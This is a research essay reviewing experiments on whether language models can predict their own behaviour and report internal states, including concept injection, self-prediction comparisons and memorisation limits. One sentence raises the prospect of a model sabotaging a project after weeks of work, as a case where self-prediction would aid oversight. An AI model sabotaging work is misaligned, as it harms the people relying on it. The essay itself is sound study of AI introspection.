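An earlier version of the test checked whether models can tell which questions they can answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models from the AI company Anthropic to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The correct value is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, so a model that gets a trivia question right in 14 of 20 attempts should give a P(IK) of 0.7.

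The models learned to predict well whether they could answer the kinds of question they had trained on. Training on trivia also helped them tell which maths and coding problems they could solve, although the probabilities they gave were often wrong. Their estimates of whether they could answer a question rose, as they should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

A model could do all of this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To address this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. The models were "somewhat better" at predicting their own P(IK) than the other's. The researchers also swapped the two models' training records and found a small effect suggesting that a model generalises better when trained on its own successes and failures than on another model's. These results hint at privileged access,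 but the effects were modest and come from one pair of models.

Correctness is also awkward to use in a test of self-knowledge, because it depends on the world as well as the model. A model that has firmly learned a false date may represent it exactly as it represents a true one, in which case introspection would not reveal the mistake.

Later work with larger models found no advantage in self-prediction. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the subject matter. When they couldn't, the two predictors were about equally good whichever model was the target. For example, Llama scored 77.6% at predicting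 its own success, and Qwen scored 78.2%.

These two scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would do about as well as either model. The scores may therefore be equal because neither model had learned much. However, Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models and without any training.

Their more practical finding is that having a record of a model's past successes and failures matters more than being that model. They trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on the successes and failures of eight models. It then predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct 2.4 percentage points more accurately than Llama's own confidence did. This isn't a fair test of privileged access, because the small model had training that Llama lacked. But the result gives anyone who wants reliable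 warnings about wrong answers a reason to use an outside model.

### When models disagree

Two models trained on similar text tend to know the same things, and this could hide a real advantage that a model has in predicting its own behaviour. If Llama recognises that it knows the answer to a question, Qwen probably knows it too, so an outsider can use Llama's confidence to predict whether Qwen will answer correctly.

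Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for an advantage that such agreement might hide. They used activations instead of asking models for predictions. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other classifiers to make the same prediction from a different model's activations. They scored each classifier by how reliably it ranked questions the target model got right above those it got wrong.

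Across all the questions, the classifiers that read another model's activations mostly did as well as those that read the target's own. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the classifiers that read the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. This held for every model on all three sets of factual questions, but not on the maths problems.

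This difference makes sense because whether a model remembers who won a minor literary prize depends on accidents of its training, while a long equation is hard for almost any model of the same size. The advantage also grew in later layers, as one would expect if the model retrieves facts step by step.

The size of the advantage is probably exaggerated, though. An outside classifier is trained on all the questions, so it learns that signs of knowledge in its own model usually mean the target knows the answer too. On the questions where the models disagree, those signs lead it to the wrong prediction, so it is misled as well as less informed. The result is good evidence that each model's activations contain some information about its own factual knowledge that other models' activations lack, but poor evidence of how much.

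The classifiers made these predictions, not the models. Anyone who can read a model's activations can use the information in them, and the experiment doesn't show that the model can put that information into words.

### Grammar and near-identical models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity directly. They chose grammar because researchers can measure exactly what a model knows about it implicitly. For example, they can compute how likely a model is to produce "a little old clock" and "an old little clock", and also ask it which phrase is better English. If the model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its answer should match its own probabilities more closely than it matches another model's.

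For two sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct measure of a model's preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A second measure, ΔMeta, is the strength of the preference the model expresses when asked. For every pair of models A and B, the researchers calculated how well A's ΔMeta correlated with B's ΔDirect. They then tested whether this correlation was unusually high when A and B were the same model. In simplified form, they fitted

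correlation = b₀ + b₁ × similarity(A, B) + b₂ × same(A, B)

where similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, and "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make b₂ positive.

Researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers they started training with. Similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, self-prediction was slightly worse than expected. They found the same in a simpler task, choosing the more likely next word, even when the text was nonsense and no choice was correct.

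If two models differ only in their random initialization, and each one's answers match the other's probabilities as well as its own, the answers can't depend on access to a particular model. But the match was weak even within one model, where the correlation between what it said about grammar and what its probabilities implied never exceeded 0.25. Most models answered questions about grammar well and also gave higher probabilities to the grammatical sentences, but they made different mistakes on the two tasks. They apparently used partly different knowledge for each, much as a person might learn grammar rules at school that don't quite match how they speak.

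Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. They also didn't train their models to predict their own behaviour. Without that training, Binder and colleagues' models also barely beat guessing.

### Claims about frontier models

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does claim to find privileged access without such training. Its test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. In two of them, a model predicts either a particular word of its future answer or what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after careful reasoning. In the other two, it either identifies which of several similar questions produced a piece of its writing or gives clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word.

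The researchers compared each model's score on itself with other models' scores on the same target. On average, models did better on themselves (p = 0.021). However, the other models had no training on the target's behaviour, so they had little to go on except what they would do themselves. A model will beat such outsiders merely by being consistent from one prompt to the next. Naphade and colleagues also did not control for similarity.

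The advantage also looks small. Their results list average scores for individual models, ranging from 55.8% to 66.9%, and a score of 64.2% for "self introspection". That last figure appears to average every model's performance on itself. If so, self-prediction beat the average of the other scores by less than one percentage point. It did better on predicting words and dilemmas, but worse on the other two tasks.

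The dilemma task is the most interesting, because careful reasoning is a long response and the model has to predict its conclusion without writing any of it. The researchers compared three probability distributions over the two options: *p* after reasoning, *p′* when the model predicted what it would conclude, and *p\** when it just gave an immediate opinion. They measured the distance between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

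KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero if the distributions are identical. In GPT-5.2, *p′* was much closer than *p\** to *p*. So the model could partly anticipate where its reasoning would lead.

The model may have done this without using any knowledge of itself. The prompt tells it that it is about to reason step by step, and this could simply lead it to consider the dilemma more broadly. The researchers' analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. When that model predicted its conclusion, one late layer spread its attention over more of the text than when the model gave an immediate opinion. Transferring this pattern to the immediate opinion accounted for 24% of the difference between the two answers. A useful control would be to ask the model what a careful stranger would conclude. If this brought its answer just as close to *p*, the improvement would not come from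 self-knowledge.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by models from other families that had given the same answer. This was true even of the Gemma 3 models, which had no private reasoning to draw on when they explained themselves. But two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and a close relative of the model might have explained its answer just as well. The comparison excluded close relatives, so it can't show whether the advantage came from introspection or from similarity between models.

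### Why the results differ

Most of these results are compatible. They differ partly because the studies test predictions of different things. Which animal a model names after "sheep, lion, cow" is a quirk that another model has little chance of guessing, so studies of quirks tend to find an advantage for M1. Other models can judge the difficulty of an exam question almost as well as M1 can, so studies of correctness find an advantage only where the models' knowledge differs.

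The studies also use different outsiders. Those in Introspect-Bench had no information about the target, while those in Binder and colleagues' test had thousands of examples of its behaviour but were different models. Song and colleagues included models nearly identical to the target, and the target had no advantage over them.

The grammar results don't refute the earlier ones, because the studies still differ in training. Song and colleagues compared near-twins that hadn't been trained to predict themselves. Binder and colleagues did train their models to do this, but didn't compare them with near-twins. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to train M1 and a near-twin on the same record of M1's answers, then test how well each predicts M1 where the two behave differently. If M1 still predicted itself better, similarity couldn't explain all of its advantage.

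### The resident and the visitor

An advantage for M1 would show a difference in access, but it would take further evidence to show that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of the world in any other way. A long-time resident of a town knows better than a visitor which streets flood, but that isn't a different kind of knowledge, because the resident learned it by walking around and looking, as the visitor is doing now.

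If self-simulation is the right explanation, M1's advantage comes from having the habits it is predicting, not from knowing more about itself. To predict that it would say "Honduras", M1 uses the same knowledge of countries and the same way of continuing a list that it would use to answer the question. Lindsey similarly thinks models predict themselves better than other models can because each has access to its own learned concepts, but he doesn't think the results demonstrate that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

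Like transparency about beliefs, this supports Christiano's view more than it weakens it, because a method that gets truthful answers about the world should also help with questions a model answers by simulating itself. But GPT-4o could do this only after training on thousands of correct answers about its own behaviour, so the researchers still had to produce special data.

An outsider can also cancel M1's advantage by running M1. For a one-word answer, this takes about as much computation as asking M1 for a prediction, and it gives the right answer every time if the sampling temperature is zero. M1 therefore has no privileged access if the term is defined by comparing methods that use the same amount of computation. Binder and colleagues admit that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

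Self-prediction would be valuable where running the model is slow, expensive or dangerous, for example to find out whether it would sabotage a project after several weeks of work. So far, models have shown the clearest advantage on short answers, which anyone can check by running the model, and little or none on longer responses or on whether they will give in to pressure. Most of this evidence comes from models released by 2024. More capable models may predict more of their own behaviour, as GPT-5.2's results on the dilemmas suggest, but an outsider with the same capabilities and a good record of the model's past behaviour might improve just as much.

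## Can a model report its own internal activity?

A model's activations are temporary, so a researcher who asks a model what it is "thinking about" cannot check its report against a record of past behaviour. One way to know the right answer is to put a known concept into the activations and see whether the model reports it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tried this on nine Claude models. Suppose the concept is bread. He first needed a list of numbers that stands for bread inside the model. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations at one layer just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words:

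v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The result, v, is a *concept vector*. In a new conversation, the prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. While the model read this question and answered it, Lindsey changed its activations at the same layer:

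h′ = h + αv

where h stands for the ordinary activations, α for the strength of the injection, and h′ for what the later layers receive. On control trials he left h alone. This method is *concept injection*. The word "bread" appears nowhere in the prompt, so someone who reads only the prompt can't tell an injection trial from a control.

### What Claude detected

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. A trial counted as a success if the model reported detecting an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released models reported an injected thought.

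The order matters because Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without that dependence passing through words the model has already written. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, went on to describe its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state as its own, but he had only indirect evidence that it does.

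Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, while strong ones made the answer about the injected concept. After a strong injection of "vegetables", the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection but mentioned the concept anyway. Under an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

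Successful answers also contained details that nobody could verify. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 claimed to see Orion and the Big Dipper vividly. The experiment supports the model's claim that a concept was injected and its identification of that concept, but the other details may be made up.

The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

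Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure describes models now several generations old. Most follow-up work uses open models, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations.

### Could the injection cause the report directly?

Injecting the concept "bread" into a model makes it more likely to say "bread" whatever it is asked. If it then says "I'm thinking about bread", it may not have detected anything about itself. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem *causal bypassing*, in which an intervention causes an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. Atkinson and colleagues had a similar concern when they checked whether a model's choices and its reports shared an internal cause.

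*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, reports that Morris and Plunkett consider the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's question the strongest existing test against causal bypassing. The vector for bread isn't directly connected to the idea of an injection, so it shouldn't by itself make the model say that one has happened.

An injection might still lead the model to report an injected thought indirectly, for instance by making it more inclined to say yes to anything. Macar and colleagues cite a test by Godet on a Mistral model, in which injections shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer about injected thoughts. Lindsey looked for this bias in Opus 4.1 and found none at the injection strength he used. The model might also have claimed to detect an injection just to get a chance to talk about the injected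 concept. Lindsey therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used more demanding controls on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked the models whether a *different* model had received an injection. With injections at certain layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its claims about itself were not evidence of introspection. With injections at other layers, it said yes more often about itself.

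Even at one of these better layers, an injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of its coherent answers to another question, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these absurd claims, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detected some of the injections. But the evidence is this difference in rates, so nobody could tell from a single "yes" whether Qwen had detected an injection or was biased toward saying yes.

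Macar and colleagues tested the bias explanation differently, on Gemma 3 27B. If an injection worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite injection would push it towards "no". They took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model was good at detecting, and injected the difference between them in both directions, A − B and B − A. In 23% of pairs, the model reported an injection for both directions, which a single push towards "yes" can't explain.

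Size alone doesn't explain why models detect concept vectors. A rule that reacts to unusually large activations would also react to random vectors of the same size. But Lindsey had to make random vectors much larger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that random noise of the same size as its concept vectors had almost no effect on a Qwen model's answers.

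### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model both detected an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts. Qwen claimed an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model claimed an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

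"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's, and was the most common wrong guess for both. Even excluding "apple", the models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect *that* something is unusual without detecting *what* it is, and then guess. The guess is sometimes right because the injection makes the right word more likely to come up. Three further experiments support this:

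- They replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread". At the layer where this helped most, Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6% to 24%, while its detection rate never rose by more than 11 percentage points. Without an injection, the stray word caused no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
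- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while right ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The results resemble the stockings study, in which shoppers misidentified what had influenced them. But the injected concept affects whether a model detects the injection at all. Macar and colleagues report that Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. So in Gemma at least, the detection mechanism is sensitive to which concept was injected, even if that information doesn't reach the answer.

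### Signals that fade before the output

When a model denies that a concept was injected, some of its layers may still contain evidence of the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them when processing later words. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it, so the stored results were the only remaining trace.

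The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so it detected practically nothing. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had merely made the model more likely to claim introspective abilities, it should have raised both figures substantially.

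To see what happened inside the model, they used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and shows what the model would output if it stopped there. Evidence of an injection appeared around layer 48 of 64. With some prompts, the probability of "yes" was close to 1 by about layer 60, but the last two or three layers sharply reduced it. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern when their models answered "no" after an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials.

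This looks like latent knowledge, though part of the signal may be general uncertainty. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls, injections barely affected answers to easy factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. With some prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the questions about injections.

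The document doesn't help every model, either. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got one of the best results on the original Qwen model, 84%, by combining meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient.

Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the model's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%.

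They also trained one small constant vector on 400 concepts to improve Gemma's answers. On 100 new concepts, this raised detection by 75 percentage points and the share of injections that Gemma both detected and named by 55 points, with no false alarms. A single constant vector can hardly contain a new detector, so it probably helped Gemma make better use of one it already had.

Rivera and Africa (2026) went further and fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, the model detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and correctly named 71.2% of concepts it hadn't trained on, again without false alarms. But an adapter has far more trainable parameters than a single vector, and Singh and colleagues point out that such training may install a new mechanism for the task. The result shows that a model can learn to report injections, but it is weaker evidence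 that the model could detect them before training.

Training a model to report an injected concept is easy because the trainer knows the correct answer. A trainer who injects "bread" can mark "bread" as right. Nobody has a comparable answer key for the activity a model produces by itself.

### How Gemma detects an injection

To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues divided the activity of Gemma's layers into *features*, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and identified two groups of features that affect the answer.

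Gemma's default answer is "no". In its later layers, features the researchers call *gates* promote this answer and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates features they call *evidence carriers* in the layers just after it. These suppress the gates, and once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "yes".

The researchers checked this by changing the features directly. On injected trials, they set the leading gates back to their normal values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. On trials without an injection, they set the gates to the values an injection would have produced, and the model claimed an injection up to 25.1% of the time. When they switched off the evidence carriers, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled.

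The gates mattered much less for naming the concept. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates reduced its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are largely separate.

The circuit also shows that in Gemma, the vector for a concept acts through intermediate steps that combine weak evidence from many features. This rules out the simplest form of causal bypassing, in which the vector happens to favour the word "yes". But many parts of the circuit seem to have ordinary functions. Gates are often active in or just before negative answers to questions of any kind. Some evidence carriers for "granite" are features for geological terms, and others respond to interjections and changes of subject in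 informal writing.

### The stage of training at which detection appears

Ordinary training doesn't include injected concepts, so models' ability to detect them is surprising. To find out when this ability arises, Macar and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of its training. They scored each version by subtracting its false alarm rate from its detection rate, so a model that can't tell trials with an injected concept from trials without one scores zero.

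After the first training stage, in which it learned to predict text, the model often reported an injection whether or not there had been one. Fine-tuning on example answers didn't help, and the model then scored −11.5 percentage points. The score became positive (+9.8 points) only after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

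The researchers repeated this stage themselves with adapters. Training on pairs gave +14.4 points, but training only on the better answer from each pair gave −13.5. When they shuffled which answer in each pair was labeled better, the score was close to zero. The subject of the training examples mattered little, since each subject area produced some ability on its own and none was necessary.

It isn't clear why comparing answers has this effect. Part of the explanation may be that DPO teaches the model to reliably answer "no" by default. The leading gate in Gemma showed its characteristic behavior after this later training but only weakly before it. Without a reliable default, a model gives too many false positives for its correct answers to be informative.

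In any case, models gained the ability as a by-product of training for something else. This supports the narrow reading of Christiano's first premise, that models acquire self-knowledge through transfer. It also extends that reading from a model's lasting habits to its current activations.

### Which concepts a model can report

Models detect some concepts far more easily than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it detected some in every category Lindsey tried.

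Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined how much information about the concept survives inside Qwen. They injected one of nine concepts, gave the model a numbered list of all nine, and used the logit lens to see which number the late layers favoured. They summarised the results as *mutual information*:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where X is the injected concept and Y is the one the layers favour. It is zero if Y provides no clue to X and log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, if Y always identifies X. Adding the document about introspection raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that prompt, the layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

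This is evidence that information about the concept persists, but Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it shows introspection. Injecting "death" makes the word "death" more likely in any context, including a numbered list, so the model could favour the right item without detecting anything about its own state.

A model may detect a concept more easily if it is already close to putting that concept into words. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found the main direction that separates the vectors the model usually detects from those it usually misses. Vectors further along this direction also tend to favour the concept's own name more strongly as the next word (a correlation of 0.61). If this pattern holds generally, models may miss internal states for which they have no ready word. Concept injection is poorly suited to testing this, because researchers usually make the vectors from words.

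### When the text gives the answer away

An injected vector isn't in the text, so a model that detects it must be using its activations. This is harder to show for activity that a model produces by itself, because the text that caused the activity may also reveal the right answer.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) worked with natural activations of this kind. They gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. For each sentence they measured how far the model's activations pointed in a chosen direction,

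s = w · h

where h is the activations and w is the direction, and then turned high and low values of s into two labels. They put labelled sentences into a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. Models did better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor their own activations.

Singh and colleagues questioned this because the labels may also reflect what the sentences mean. If w separates kind acts from cruel ones, a model can label the sentences by judging the acts. The researchers trained simple classifiers on *input embeddings*, the fixed numbers that stand for each word before the first layer processes it. These classifiers had no access to the activity that the labels described. But when the labels came from the direction along which the activations vary most, the classifiers did at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B.

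In a second test, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the direction w. The new direction no longer corresponded to a moral judgement, although the labels for the models still came from real activations. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

The classifiers show that the models *could* have relied on the text, but not that they did. The results with shuffled labels are stronger evidence, since a model that could read its activations freely should have learned some arbitrary directions too. Still, learning such a direction from a list of examples would be hard even for a model with perfect access to its activations.

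The same problem affects a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) of how models handle conflicting beliefs. For example, a prompt might claim that Rome is the capital of France. The model then has to predict which of three categories describes how strongly its activations reflect each answer. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct category for its original belief 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifier scored 57% from only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

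### Controlling activations as a test of access

Another approach is to ask a model to change its activations. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking about aquariums or not thinking about them. The activations aligned more with the concept of aquariums when the models were told to think about them. This worked for every model, but the prompt names aquariums, so a model doesn't need access to its own state to do it.

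Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations by imitating the examples with one of the two labels. Aoki and colleagues object that if those examples are kind sentences, a model can do this by writing another sentence that is kind. When the experimenters replace the model's answer with a fixed sentence, its activations may still reflect the sentence it would have written.

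Aoki and colleagues therefore borrowed a design from *neurofeedback*, in which people try to change their brain activity with only a score to guide them. They told a model to repeat one neutral sentence 50 times and maximise a score, without saying how they calculated it. The score came from a classifier that read the model's activations and measured, for example, how positive they were. It rewarded positive activations in half of the comparison and negative ones in the other half, so a model that used the feedback should have shifted its activations in opposite directions in the two halves.

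The researchers tested four open models on three sets of sentences at five layers, and measured both the activations and what the models said about the sentence. Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. But the differences were small, and more than half came from the sentences about sentiment. On that set, the activations of all four models drifted towards the positive whatever the score rewarded, even when the score was random.

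Success would have been good evidence that the model can read its activations, because the text doesn't reveal what the score measures. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, as Aoki and colleagues acknowledge. A model might be able to read its activations but not change them while writing a fixed sentence, or it might not be able to work out the rule from 50 scores.

### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

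Concept injection avoids the problem of text that reveals the answer, but Lindsey's version has only two kinds of trial. The claims "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are both true on injected trials and both false on control trials. A model could therefore score perfectly by detecting only that something is unusual.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the second claim is true. They put a passage in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and wanted to relate everything to it, but they did not alter its activations. They call this the "gaslight" condition.

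The researchers first gave the models only two possible answers, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on Lindsey's original trials, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three.

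The two-answer result is less damaging than it looks. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi has to choose between an injected thought and nothing, and "injected thought" is arguably the better description. The failure with three answers is more serious, but part of that test requires no introspection, because the passage about sushi is in the prompt. A model that can't use that passage to recognise a manipulated prompt may be struggling with the task.

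Singh and colleagues argue that success on the original two kinds of trial isn't evidence that a model detects interventions on its activations in particular, but they don't conclude that the models lack introspection. They add that a model could pass their harder test without a second-order representation, for example by learning a telltale sign of each kind of manipulation.

They couldn't run the test on Claude. Lindsey did show that Claude models can, in one respect, keep an injected concept separate from the text. He injected a word such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so the injection hadn't simply made them misread the sentence. But he didn't ask them whether a thought came from an injection or from the prompt, the question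 the open models got wrong.

### A dedicated mechanism or general anomaly detection?

For the open models, the evidence favours general anomaly detection. They confuse injections with strange prompts, and Gemma's circuit seems to consist largely of features with other uses. In some prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, when they had injected the concept into its activations. When the prompt also included the document about introspection, Qwen's accuracy was 84% with this false description and 70% with the true one. Qwen evidently detected the injection without identifying what kind of intervention it was.

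A general anomaly detector can still give a model privileged access in Aoki and colleagues' sense. That access probably wouldn't meet Song and colleagues' stricter standard, because a classifier that reads the activations could do the same job with little compute.

One of Lindsey's experiments on Claude fits this explanation less well. He asked Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. When he repeated the experiment and also injected "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason.

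Here the injection made the model less likely to report that something was wrong, whereas a detector of unusual activations would have made it more likely to. Neither injecting a random word nor injecting "bread" after the answer had this effect. The model seems to compare what it said with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say. This check on its own activity is narrow but useful, and perhaps helps it recognise words that a user has inserted into its response.

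The check worked best with injections slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting at the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through, had no effect on the check. Lindsey therefore suspects that Claude has several separate circuits, each with a limited purpose. He found no evidence of a general system that can answer any question about the model's internal states.

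Neither kind of circuit would help much with the ordinary activity a user might ask about. When the retailer's model compares £18 with £31, its activations are normal for a prompt about two kettles and lead to the answer it gives. An anomaly detector would detect nothing unusual, and a check for unintended words would find no mismatch. The model would need another way to report that it was comparing the prices.

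## Are there facts about itself that a model cannot know?

A model that can't report a habit, an activation or a hidden trigger may only lack the right training. But a model's construction might prevent it from knowing some facts about itself, however it is trained. It may be too small to hold its own description, its predictions may change its behaviour, its layers run in a fixed order, and training alters the parameters it is learning about. If any of these limits also applies to knowledge of the world, that limit is not evidence that self-knowledge differs in kind.

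### Is a model big enough to describe itself?

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and stores each one as a 16-bit number. A full list of them takes up

70 billion × 16 bits = 1.12 trillion bits

To find out how much a model can memorise, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They used larger and larger sets of strings until the amount the models memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model could memorise

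70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

or 22.5% of its own description. The number of parameters cancels out, so the share is the same for a model of any size. Memorising that much would also leave no room for Paris or kettles.

Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted only facts that a model could produce on request, such as the birthdays of invented people. They found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, or 12.5% of the description. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random data on small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, or 5%. Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to 70 billion is an extrapolation. Even their estimate, the highest, would have to be more than four times larger for the whole description to fit.

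A less precise description of a model would be shorter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits did not reduce their models' knowledge, so half the bits might describe a model well enough. A model that can memorise 2 bits per parameter could memorise a quarter of this shorter description.

Knowledge of the world has the same limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. Our model couldn't memorise the parameters of a different model of its own size either, though it could memorise those of a model with nearly 16 billion. The only difference is that a bigger model gets closer to holding all of Wikidata but no closer to holding itself, because the description of a model grows as fast as its storage. This hardly matters for useful self-knowledge,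 since a fact like "I pick the cheaper product" takes up very little space.

### Programs that print themselves

A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code, which seems to show that something can contain a complete description of itself. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give this example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

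The first line stores a template of the program under the name s. The second prints the template with its gap filled by s, in quotation marks. The program needs only one copy of the template because that copy serves as both the text to print and the text to insert.

So no general law prevents a thing from describing itself completely, and the figure of a fifth isn't a proof, because it assumes that a model's parameters are as patternless as random strings. A network whose parameters followed a simple rule could reproduce them all. For example, a network whose parameters are all zero outputs zero whichever one you ask about. But nobody knows a short rule that generates the parameters of a trained language model. A language model also can't handle its parameters as data, as the Python program can with its template.

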